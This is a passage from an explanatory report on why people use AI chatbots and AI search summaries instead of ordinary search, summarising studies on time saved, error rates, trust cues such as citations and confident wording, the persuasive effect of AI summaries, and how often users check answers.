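Agarwal and Sen studied paid volunteers in the United States who used Chrome on a computer, but many people search mostly on their phones. Radsch expects the effect to be stronger on phones, which is plausible because an Overview takes up more of a small screen and, as Chapekis and colleagues note, may not show any sources until the user taps "Show more". But phone users may also look for quick facts more often and be less likely to click even without an Overview, so there would be fewer clicks for it to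 prevent.

Two weeks is also too short to show how habits develop. Sen told Seufert that people may learn to scroll past Overviews, as they can ignore other things on a page, which would shrink the effect. Or Google may move search further towards AI Mode, where people click even less. Google's May 2026 change to the "Show more" button, which takes people from an Overview into AI Mode, came after the experiment and makes the second possibility more likely.

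## Why people choose a chatbot over a search engine

People have to choose to use ChatGPT, whereas Google shows Overviews to people who never asked for them. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a landlord can keep a deposit could just as easily have used a search engine. Many people who make this choice know that the answer could be wrong. They mostly say they do it to save time and effort, and experiments suggest that a chatbot often does save both. Whether that is worth any extra errors depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, which users find much harder to judge than the time and effort saved.

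### The reasons people give

Researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 20 people about using AI to find news. All of them preferred it to going directly to a news publisher, according to CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026). They described AI as more convenient, less biased and better at giving comprehensive information efficiently. "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect," said Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, but many thought the trade-off was worth it for most of what they did.

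The Center for News, Technology & Innovation heard similar things when it interviewed 53 people in the United States and India in October 2025. Interviewers asked them to share their screens and think aloud while using a chatbot, and to talk through some of their old conversations. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found chatbots faster than searching or browsing, especially for tedious jobs such as comparing information from several websites. Most wanted information they could act on, rather than information for its own sake.

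The people CNTI interviewed also liked adjusting answers by asking for simpler explanations or more detail, and some did this to explain difficult ideas to their children. Many complained that news stories assume background knowledge, so they asked a chatbot who a politician was or how another country's legal system worked. A search engine can also find explanations for beginners, but readers have to look for one at the right level and can't ask questions about it.

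People also liked chatbots' short sentences, clear headings and lack of advertisements, sidebars and paywalls, although Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that this could change as AI companies look for ways to make money. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans who had used both ChatGPT and Google. Among those who used Google every day but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly, the absence of ads was the most popular design feature of ChatGPT. Even people who neither trusted ChatGPT nor found it human-like appreciated this.

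CNTI's interviewees enjoyed the upbeat tone of chatbots, and several felt comfortable asking things they might not ask a person for fear of being judged. Fear of judgment helps explain why someone would ask a chatbot instead of a friend, but not why they would choose it over Google, since a Google search doesn't involve asking a person either. Others stayed with one chatbot because they had spent time customising it and could look up their earlier conversations.

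The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford, asked a much larger group about using chatbots for news. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers 45 countries and territories. The table shows the reasons users gave.

| Reason for using a chatbot for news | Share of users |
|---|---|
| More depth or explanation | 42% |
| Faster than other ways of getting news | 39% |
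| Summarises complicated stories | 36% |
| Can get an answer to any question | 35% |
| Brings together stories from different outlets | 35% |
| Translates news into their language | 33% |
| The first place they go for most things | 24% |
| Simply prefer interacting with a chatbot | 23% |

Asking follow-up questions was the most common way of using chatbots for news, at 42%. The low figure in the last row suggests that most people use a chatbot for what it does for them, not because they enjoy chatting with it.

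### What the interviews and surveys leave out

None of these studies can show how many people would choose a chatbot over a search engine. The Northwestern researchers compared using AI with going to a publisher, which many people wouldn't do for a quick question. The Reuters Institute found that only 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 1% call AI their main source.

Most of the people in these studies had also already chosen to use chatbots. CNTI excluded anyone who used a chatbot less than once a week. None of its interviewees described inaccurate or outdated answers as a deal breaker, but the study would have excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots because of a bad answer.

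In a Reuters Institute survey, only 17% of people who don't use chatbots trusted news from them, compared with 44% of users. The institute thinks trust influences whether people try chatbots for news. People may also come to trust a tool because they find it useful, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

Yazan and colleagues asked about the trade-off more directly in their 2025 survey. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that ChatGPT's ease of use would make them choose it over Google even if some of what it told them was wrong or misleading. The average was 3.5 among people who used both every day and 2.4 among those who used only Google every day. But the question didn't specify how much of the information would be wrong, so someone who agreed might have been thinking of one mistake a month and might answer differently if it were one answer in five.

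People can choose a chatbot for some things and still use search. CNTI's interviewees switched between chatbots, search engines, news sites and official sources. In another small study, described by Search Engine Land, even heavy users of AI cross-checked with Google or visited other web pages.

### Time and accuracy in experiments

Experiments can assign similar people to different tools and measure whether they gain the benefits that people report in interviews. For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) recruited 90 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant chose between two SUVs for a delivery business five times, each time working out which had more cargo space for its length.

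One group used a search engine that returned links. The other used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered in text but could not hold a conversation. People with the AI tool averaged 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 for people with the search engine. The AI group also sent fewer queries, 1.9 instead of 2.5, because they often asked the whole question at once instead of looking up one vehicle or measurement at a time.

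On the first four tasks, the two groups were about equally accurate, with an estimated 95% chance of a right choice with the AI tool and 92% with the search engine, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the fifth task, the researchers had picked a vehicle that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, the Toyota 4Runner. The model often confused the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up and its space with them folded down. Only 47% of people with the AI tool chose the right vehicle, compared with 93% of those with the search engine.

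Of the 51 people using the AI tool, 27 got the last task wrong, and 23 of those had sent only one query. Most of the 23 had pasted in the question from the instructions. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all received accurate answers and chose correctly. Asking a single complex question was therefore quick but risky in this case, because the model had to find four measurements and do the arithmetic in one go.

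The experiment is useful mainly as evidence of what people do when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, and most of them accepted it. The 47% doesn't measure how often people go wrong with chatbots in general, because the researchers chose the question to produce an error. They also ran the experiment in spring 2023 with a model that did not search the web, and a current chatbot would probably find the right figure.

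A larger experiment produced better results for the chatbot. In *A New Era of Online Search?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,500 Americans either ChatGPT or Google and asked them to find the best of three smartphones or theme parks, using criteria the researchers had set. Participants could also visit other websites. Those with ChatGPT were faster and more likely to find the right answer. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' summary of the study, *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, reports that 59% of ChatGPT users picked the right theme park, compared with 39% of Google users.

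The theme park task was harder because the relevant facts were difficult to find. People using Google had to open several pages and combine the information themselves, and most got the wrong answer. The two experiments are compatible because a chatbot can help a lot when facts are hard to gather and hurt when it gets one wrong.

In a smaller study, *Rethinking Search* (2025), university students worked on a set of academic problems using GPT, Google or both. Those who had only GPT finished in about 19 minutes on average, and those who had only Google took about 24. Students who used both took about 30 minutes but had the highest accuracy. The extra 11 minutes compared with GPT alone may be worthwhile for coursework, but few people would take that long over a casual question.

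### When people feel more successful than they are

In the SUV experiment, people who used the AI tool rated their experience 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for those who used the search engine. The two groups rated the reliability of their results almost the same, even though many people in the AI group had received a wrong figure. Spatharioti and colleagues take this as a sign that those people hadn't noticed the error.

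*How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary Bing with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which gives written answers with citations. Participants put in less effort with Bing Chat, had a better experience and found it no less credible. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) adds that people felt more successful with Bing Chat, although they performed no better.

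That feeling can be reasonable, since someone who gets the same result with fewer clicks has succeeded more easily and may report this as being more successful. The feeling becomes a problem when the result is worse. The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience* describes an early experiment in which people using ChatGPT were more satisfied than those using Google but did worse at fact-checking.

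*Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025) found a similar pattern for health questions. Its 22 participants used an interface that offered both web search and chat. Those who mainly used chat were more confident even when their accuracy was low, according to a 2026 paper by Yazan and colleagues. With so few participants, this result is only suggestive.

Average accuracy can also hide the effect of a chatbot's errors. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people checked claims with help from either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. The ChatGPT group was faster and about as accurate overall, but it was less accurate when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. Someone who tries a chatbot on a few easy questions would notice the time saved but would be unlikely to discover this drop in accuracy.

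Results on learning are mixed. In an experiment with 120 people, *From Search to Dialogue* (Schätzle, Walenta and colleagues, 2026) found that participants were more satisfied with what they had learned after using ChatGPT than after using Google. More satisfied participants also did better on a quiz, but this doesn't establish that participants learned more with ChatGPT.

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked participants to spend eight days learning about nutrition, using either ChatGPT or Google without AI Overviews. The ChatGPT group scored 11.6 on the final test and the Google group 12.9, though the difference was not statistically significant. On one question that involved reading a nutrition label, 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group answered correctly. Some ChatGPT users had complained that it didn't show them real labels.

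People nevertheless described being satisfied in 88% of their diary entries about ChatGPT and 89% of those about Google. The comparison is weak because only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished the study. Those who dropped out may have been less happy with the tool, or just tired of keeping a diary.

### When a chatbot is slower

Chatbots don't always save time. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalogue of several thousand. One group had menus for the date and type of event and a simple search box, as on a ticket website. Another had only a chatbot, and a third had both. Participants had a 1 in 20 chance of winning a ticket to the event they picked, which gave them a reason to find one they wanted to see.

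| | Menus | Chatbot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average search time | 2.8 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Satisfaction with the chosen event, from 1 to 7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Average value placed on a ticket | $28 | $25 | $30 |

People with only the chatbot were slower and less satisfied than people with only the menus or with both tools. They also valued their tickets less than people with both tools, but the $3 gap between the chatbot-only and menu-only groups was not statistically significant. The researchers tested three models, including GPT-5.4, and using a newer one made no significant difference.

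Allu and Kagan give two explanations. Without a menu, people had to guess what was in the catalogue, so they searched too narrowly or asked for kinds of events that it didn't have. Typing requests and waiting for replies also took effort, and people often settled for something near the top of the list. Those who already had a particular artist, venue or team in mind did just as well with the chatbot.

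The experiment involved one shop's catalogue, and menus can cover a catalogue but not the whole web. Still, it suggests that being able to ask for anything, one of the reasons people give for liking chatbots, is more useful to people who know roughly what they want than to those who would recognise a good option only when they saw it.

Saving time may not be enough to make people switch to a chatbot. Most participants in Kaiser and colleagues' experiment said they would rather use Google for future searches, even though ChatGPT had been faster and more accurate. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions attributes this partly to habit and trust in search engines. People might answer differently today, because ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in 2024, a quarter of the number OpenAI reported in September 2026.

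### When accepting more errors is reasonable

Choosing a source that makes mistakes can be rational if the alternative also makes them. In the theme park task, 61% of people using Google got the wrong answer. Someone who avoided chatbots because of their errors would get problems like that wrong more often.

Searching the web can also make people more confident in something false. *The Decision to Verify* describes five experiments, published by Aslett and colleagues in 2024, on how people judge news stories. Searching online to check a false or misleading article made people 18–22% more likely to rate it as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

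Those experiments concerned false news, which is unusually hard for search engines because the people who believe a false story may have written much of what is available about it. They also compared searching with not searching, so they can't show that a chatbot would have done better. But they undermine the assumption that anyone who uses ordinary search instead of AI will find the truth.

Many questions also have low stakes. In the audit of trending searches, more than half of the Overviews were about sports or entertainment. Getting the wrong year for a film usually has no consequences, so spending several minutes checking it would be a waste, even for someone who knows exactly how often the answers are wrong.

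A simple rule captures this trade-off. Ignoring everything except time and errors, a person should use the chatbot when

value of the time saved > added probability of an error × cost of an error

The "added probability" is how much more likely the person is to end up with a wrong answer by using the chatbot instead of ordinary search. Suppose a chatbot saves 4 minutes and the person values an hour at $20. The time is worth 4/60 × $20, or about $1.33. If the chatbot raises the chance of a wrong answer by 5 percentage points, using it is worthwhile only if

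cost of an error < $1.33 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $27

The chatbot is the better choice for a question about a film, because a mistake would cost much less than $27, but a mistake about whether a plane ticket is refundable could easily cost more.

If the chatbot is faster and more accurate, as in the theme park task, it is the better choice however much a mistake would cost. If it is slower and no more accurate, speed and accuracy give no reason to use it. Some people would also pay a little to avoid ads and paywalls. If avoiding them is worth 50 cents, the limit in the example rises from about $27 to about $37.

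The SUV experiment shows how much the result depends on the kind of question. The AI tool saved 1.8 minutes per task, worth 60 cents at $20 an hour. It did not significantly raise the risk of error on the four ordinary tasks, but raised it by 46 percentage points on the one the researchers had chosen to be difficult. The table shows how much a mistake could cost before the time saved is no longer worth it, for different shares of difficult questions.

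| Share of questions like the difficult task | Added probability of an error | Worth it if a mistake costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.46 points | $130 |
| 5% | 2.3 points | $26 |
| 20%, as in the experiment | 9.2 points | $6.50 |
| 100% | 46 points | $1.30 |

These amounts are only illustrations, since GPT-3.5 is long out of date. But users of a newer model still can't work out whether the limit is $130 or $6.50 without knowing how many of their questions the chatbot gets wrong.

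### Why users cannot fill in the numbers

The time saved is the easiest quantity in the rule to estimate because people experience it directly. In the ticket experiment, people who had only the chatbot were slower and less satisfied with the search, so they seem to have noticed that it was going badly.

The added probability of an error is much harder to estimate. It is the chatbot's error rate minus the error rate the same person would have had with ordinary search. Published figures seldom include the rate for search, and the chatbot's rate varies with the subject, the wording of the question and the version of the model. In the $1.33 example, if the chatbot added 1 percentage point of error, it would be worth using when a mistake would cost up to $133. If it added 10 points, the limit would fall to about $13.

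People are not good at recognising when a chatbot's answer is wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The answers came with indicators of how confident people should be in them, but people still gave correct answers an average rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. That gap is only about a sixth of the typical spread in the ratings.

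Satisfaction may have been a better guide in the ticket experiment than in the SUV one because people can tell whether they want to see a concert, but can't tell whether an SUV holds 47 cubic feet or 90 just by reading the number. A wrong figure is as quick to read as a right one, so it saves as much time and feels as helpful.

The cost of an error is also hard to estimate, because a few expensive mistakes can outweigh all the cheap ones. If 99 wrong answers in 100 do no harm and the other one costs $5,000, the average cost is $50, well over the $27 limit. But a person could use the chatbot for years before getting the expensive answer, and until then mistakes would seem to cost nothing. The person who chooses the chatbot may also not be the one who loses money, for example when they pass on wrong advice to a relative.

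People seem to sort questions by how serious they look. The people Northwestern interviewed used chatbots to get a quick idea of a subject but still went to authoritative news outlets for high-stakes stories. Some of CNTI's Indian interviewees asked a chatbot what a visa application required, then went to the official website to confirm the steps and apply.

This is a sensible shortcut, since an error can cost anything from nothing to thousands of dollars, and people often have some idea of how much before they ask. They don't need to know the chatbot's error rate to use it. But the shortcut fails when a question looks less serious than it is. Someone planning a dinner may think "which cheeses go in this salad?" is only a cooking question, without realising that it is also a medical question if a guest is pregnant.

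## How people judge an answer without checking it

Most people who read an AI search answer don't open its sources, so they have to judge it by what they can see. They may notice citations, confident wording, detail or good ratings from other users.

Detail, confidence and references are reasonable signs to go by when a person answers a question, because they are harder to produce for someone who doesn't know the answer. A plumber who has never seen a certain type of boiler will usually hesitate over a question about it and say little. A language model can write a detailed, confident paragraph with references whether or not the facts are right.

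### Li and Aral's experiment

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several of these cues on 4,927 US adults. In March and April 2024, all participants read the same answers to nine queries. The researchers took the answers from an early version of AI Overviews. Five queries were policy questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime, and the other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change.

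After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the rating for bias, so that a higher number always meant more trust, and averaged the five ratings. They also asked participants how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend interested in the subject.

Each participant was randomly assigned to one of six groups. One group saw the plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the same text laid out like one of Google's featured snippets, with a statement that AI had not created it. The other four groups each saw the AI version with one addition: reference links, coloured highlighting of certain and uncertain claims, a rating from other users, or a short explanation of how Google's AI search works.

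| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer instead of ordinary search result | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| References instead of none | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad reference instead of all valid | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Highlighting instead of none | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only uncertain claims highlighted, instead of both kinds | −0.34 | −0.49 |
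| Low user rating instead of high | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Explanation instead of none | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Most of these effects are small. An average rating rises by 0.09 if one person in 11 gives a rating one point higher and nobody else changes theirs.

The AI label had an even smaller effect on trust, and that effect may be due to chance. Li and Aral checked their results by repeatedly shuffling people between the groups and recalculating the differences. The shuffled groups differed in trust by at least as much as the real ones 27% of the time, compared with 2.4% for willingness to share. This is decent evidence that people were less willing to share an answer from AI, but only weak evidence that they trusted it less. The two versions also had different layouts, so the label may not be the only cause.

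People with a college degree, people who had worked in technology and frequent users of AI trusted the AI answers more than other participants did, and Republicans trusted them more than Democrats did. On average, telling participants that Google's use of high-quality web results reduces errors did not affect their trust, but it did raise trust among those who had never used generative AI.

Inflation was the only subject on which the AI label significantly lowered trust, and the answer to that query was wrong. It listed higher government spending and lower taxes as ways to fight inflation, but these are measures against deflation, which was the subject of its source article. Perhaps the label matters more when readers already have a reason to doubt the answer. But with nine subjects, the result for inflation could also be due to chance.

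The experiment measured trust in answers that the researchers supplied, not what people do in their own searches. Participants hadn't asked the questions and had no use for the answers, and the researchers had warned them that they might see fictitious information. Li and Aral also found that people with higher trust clicked slightly more. But they counted clicks anywhere on the page, including on the rating questions, so the count is a poor measure of how closely people examined an answer.

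### Citations

A human author who cites a source has usually read it and is willing to let readers check it. Someone who invents references risks their reputation. The links in an AI Overview are weaker evidence, because Google may choose them to fit the text, and Xu and colleagues found in their audit that the links don't always support it.

In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust, and it made no detectable difference whether they were all valid. The researchers call this a "veneer of rigor". But they tested bad references by replacing only one link in an answer. For five of the seven queries in this comparison, the new link was broken, and for the other two it led to an irrelevant page. People could notice the problem only if they clicked on that link. The result shows that people overlook a single bad link, but not that they would trust an answer just as much if all its sources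 were invented.

References had a larger effect on people without a college degree, people who had not worked in technology, and Democrats. The effect did not differ significantly with how often people used AI, so experience with AI did not seem to make them more wary of its references.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people got no citations, some got one per answer and some got five. For part of the group, the researchers replaced all the links with ones from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might come with a link about a film.

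In a study by Ding and colleagues, citations raised trust, and one citation raised it about as much as five. People trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones, but on average more than answers with none. This partly conflicts with Li and Aral's finding that invalid links didn't reduce trust. The most likely reason is that Ding and colleagues replaced every link, so anyone who looked at one could see that something was wrong.

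Participants could see a citation's web address only by moving the mouse over it, and they did this for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. But 42% of the people who were shown citations looked at one at least once, and someone who found an irrelevant link may have rated later answers lower too. The comparison of zero, one and five citations also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although they came from only 303 people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

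Similar evidence comes from people using AI for their own purposes. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where users typed a request, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems side by side and voted for the better one. The researchers collected 12,652 votes in spring 2025 and estimated how features of an answer affected its chance of winning.

People tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. The estimated effect on preference was almost the same for citations that supported the claim (0.29) as for irrelevant ones (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

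These are only correlations. A system that searches more thoroughly may write a better answer and also attach more links of both kinds, so voters may have liked the answer rather than the links. Voters also tended to prefer answers that cited social media or community blogs and to vote against ones that cited Wikipedia, a pattern that does not obviously favour accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or not recent enough.

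### Approval by other users

Readers of an AI answer about vaccines usually haven't found out whether it was right, so their approval mostly reflects how helpful it seemed. Restaurant ratings are more useful because the people who gave them have eaten there. An AI system may also write a new answer each time, so earlier readers may have rated a different text.

Li and Aral showed participants a rating for the topic rather than for the particular answer. It gave the percentage of users who had supposedly found AI information on the topic helpful. The researchers picked this percentage at random, from 65 to 95 for a high rating and from 5 to 35 for a low one, so it had no connection with the quality of the answer. People who saw a low figure still trusted the same text 0.21 points less.

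That effect is the difference in trust between answers with good ratings and answers with bad ones, so it isn't directly comparable to the effect of references, though it is more than twice as large. On average, people who saw ratings trusted the answers about as much as people who didn't. If participants saw high and low ratings equally often, a high rating raised trust by roughly 0.1 points and a low one reduced it by the same amount.

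### Confident wording

People who are unsure of something often say "probably" or "I think". They lose credibility if they are confidently wrong too often, so they have a reason to be careful. AI answers tend to leave such phrases out, partly because of how developers train and test the models. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 review of how people and machines express doubt, describes overconfidence as a frequent problem in language models and argues that the models should imitate some of the ways people signal uncertainty.

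In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much confident wording misleads people. They showed 301 Americans questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and the others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

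The researchers compared these ratings with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer being correct. This number, which users don't normally see, was a fairly good guide to which answers were right, and the comparison shows how much of that information is missing from the text.

One measure was calibration error. The researchers sorted the answers into groups by how confident people were in them, then compared each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

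calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct)

If people give 20 answers a 90% chance of being right and only 12 (60%) are right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points. People's calibration error, which is based on such gaps, was much larger than the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were too confident.

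The other measure was how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, calculated as how often a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People's ratings gave 59% or 60%, while the models' internal confidence gave 75% to 78%.

The choice of questions may partly explain the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right. Someone used to ChatGPT doing better would have rated these answers too highly. But this doesn't explain why people had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

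In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose with each step. Expressing doubt can therefore make people less confident in an answer, which helps if the model does so when it is likely to be wrong. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers.

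Most participants had little else to judge the answer by. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, the participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Someone who knows little about a subject may therefore do no better by overruling an AI answer on a hunch.

Highlighting is another way to show doubt. In Li and Aral's experiment, green marked claims for which Google had found similar content online, and orange marked claims for which it had found conflicting content or none. Answers with only orange highlighting got much lower ratings than those with both colours. The researchers report that both versions lowered trust, but if participants saw the two versions equally often, the figures imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and that the two colours together hardly changed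 it.

This loss of trust was mostly sensible, because the researchers had used orange to mark claims they knew conflicted with evidence online. But it gives search companies a reason not to mark doubtful claims, since a company that does may look less reliable than one that doesn't.

People also judge an answer by how fluently it is written. A person who writes clearly about tax law probably understands some of it. But nearly all AI answers are fluent, so fluency can't help a reader pick out the wrong ones.

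### Length and explanations

A detailed answer from a person suggests knowledge, because details take effort and give the listener more chances to catch a mistake. An AI can produce details with almost no effort, and a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues varied length as well as wording. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a level of confidence. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the long explanations did not help them identify the right answers. Given a right and a wrong answer, people rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

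A much smaller study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found something similar when 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanation of its earlier answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%. Predicting what a model will say is a different task from judging whether it is right, but in both cases explanations made people think they understood more than they did.

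Users of Search Arena also preferred longer answers. The preference was about half as strong for simple factual questions, which made up less than a fifth of the requests. This suggests that people prefer longer answers partly because some questions call for them. Someone who asks for a comparison of five laptops has good reason to want a longer answer than someone who asks for a date.

More recent work is a little more encouraging about people's ability to spot errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that participants were significantly more confident in a model's correct responses than in its incorrect ones. Many of them saw information about the model's uncertainty, which may have helped. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people did somewhat better than guessing, so the two results are consistent.

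### Summaries that change opinions

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an answer changes what someone thinks, which trust ratings don't show. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who audited AI Overviews.) In April 2025, the researchers showed 2,004 US adults a mock Google results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

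Every page on a subject had the same 12 results, in random order. Four covered benefits, four covered harms and four were neutral. Some participants saw only these results. For the others, the researchers added, at the top or middle of the page, an AI summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the results on the page, so they contained no new information.

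Participants then rated how good, beneficial and wise practices such as drinking raw milk were, on a six-point scale. Compared with pages that had no summary, summaries of the benefits made ratings 0.38 points more favourable, and summaries of the harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of the typical spread in ratings.

The effects on what people planned to do were less consistent. Summaries of harms made people less likely to say they would consume the product, and also changed their views on policy. Summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

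Summaries at the top of the page changed people's attitudes more than those in the middle, although the difference was clear only for summaries of harms. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. It also didn't change how much people said they trusted the summary, so a summary could change attitudes more without seeming more trustworthy.

The effect is probably smaller in real searches than in this experiment. The summaries were one-sided by design, while a real AI Overview on raw milk might well mention both benefits and risks. Participants couldn't click on the results, and the web addresses were invented, so people couldn't judge a result by the reputation of a familiar site. The researchers also measured opinions only once, right after people saw the page, so the shifts may not have lasted.

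### Distrusting AI and still believing the answer

People trust an answer slightly less, if anything, when they know it comes from AI, but AI summaries still change their opinions. Both findings can be true because the experiments make different comparisons. Li and Aral kept the text the same and changed who had supposedly written it, while Xu, Dash and colleagues compared reading a summary with not reading one. If people trust a summary slightly less because it comes from AI, it can still keep most of its effect on their opinions.

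In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues describe a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

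Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale after people read the messages. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, which was not a significant difference, and almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. Nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label, so they hadn't missed it.

Gallegos and colleagues had no control group that read nothing, so some of the 9.74 points may have come from asking people the same question twice. They also chose policies on which few people had firm views, and calling the model an "expert" may have reduced any objection to AI. Older participants did respond less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

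Other studies have found a bigger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. In another, people rated the source as less competent once they knew it was AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

General trust in AI matters somewhat. In the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, summaries of benefits clearly changed attitudes only among people whose trust in AI was about average or higher. But summaries of harms changed attitudes by similar amounts whether or not people trusted AI, so distrusting AI does not reliably protect people from being swayed.

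People may not notice this influence. In an experiment in *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries next to reviews by other users. They mostly said they found the reviews more useful, and they sided with the reviews when the two disagreed. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way. People who tell pollsters they don't pay much attention to AI summaries may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

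Changing how accurate people think an AI is may not change how much they follow it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants made an initial judgment, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their judgment. Some received extra information, which raised their estimates of the AI's accuracy by 5.8 points out of 100 for one of its two possible recommendations. But they did not move meaningfully further towards its recommendations than people without that information. The difference may have been too small to matter, and a stronger warning or endorsement might do more.

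## What people know about the errors and how often they check

Surveys show that most people who use AI for search do so knowing that it makes mistakes. Few trust it completely, and a majority say they check what it tells them. But they seem to check less often than they say, and in experiments many people accept false answers that they could have checked in a few minutes.

### What people know

In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said it rarely does, and 2% said it never does. People who used AI were about as aware of its mistakes as people who didn't. Only 11% of the whole sample found its results very trustworthy.

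Three of the five researchers work for Google, which benefits if the public seems well informed about AI's limits. The survey asked about generative AI in general, including images and video. Someone can know that chatbots make things up but not think of it when reading the summary at the top of a results page.

However, polling about those summaries also shows limited trust. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025. Among people who had seen the summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or no trust. Twenty percent found them extremely or very useful and another 52% somewhat useful. Since 72% found them at least somewhat useful and only 53% had at least some trust in them, at least 19% found them useful without trusting them much.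 A summary that someone doesn't trust can still remind them of a name or suggest what to search for next.

Trust also depends on the subject. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 how much they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots. Each person rated two of six subjects.

| Subject | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
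|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

People trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television and social media, but less than experts and online search. Many people therefore use chatbots even though they consider search engines more reliable. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach.

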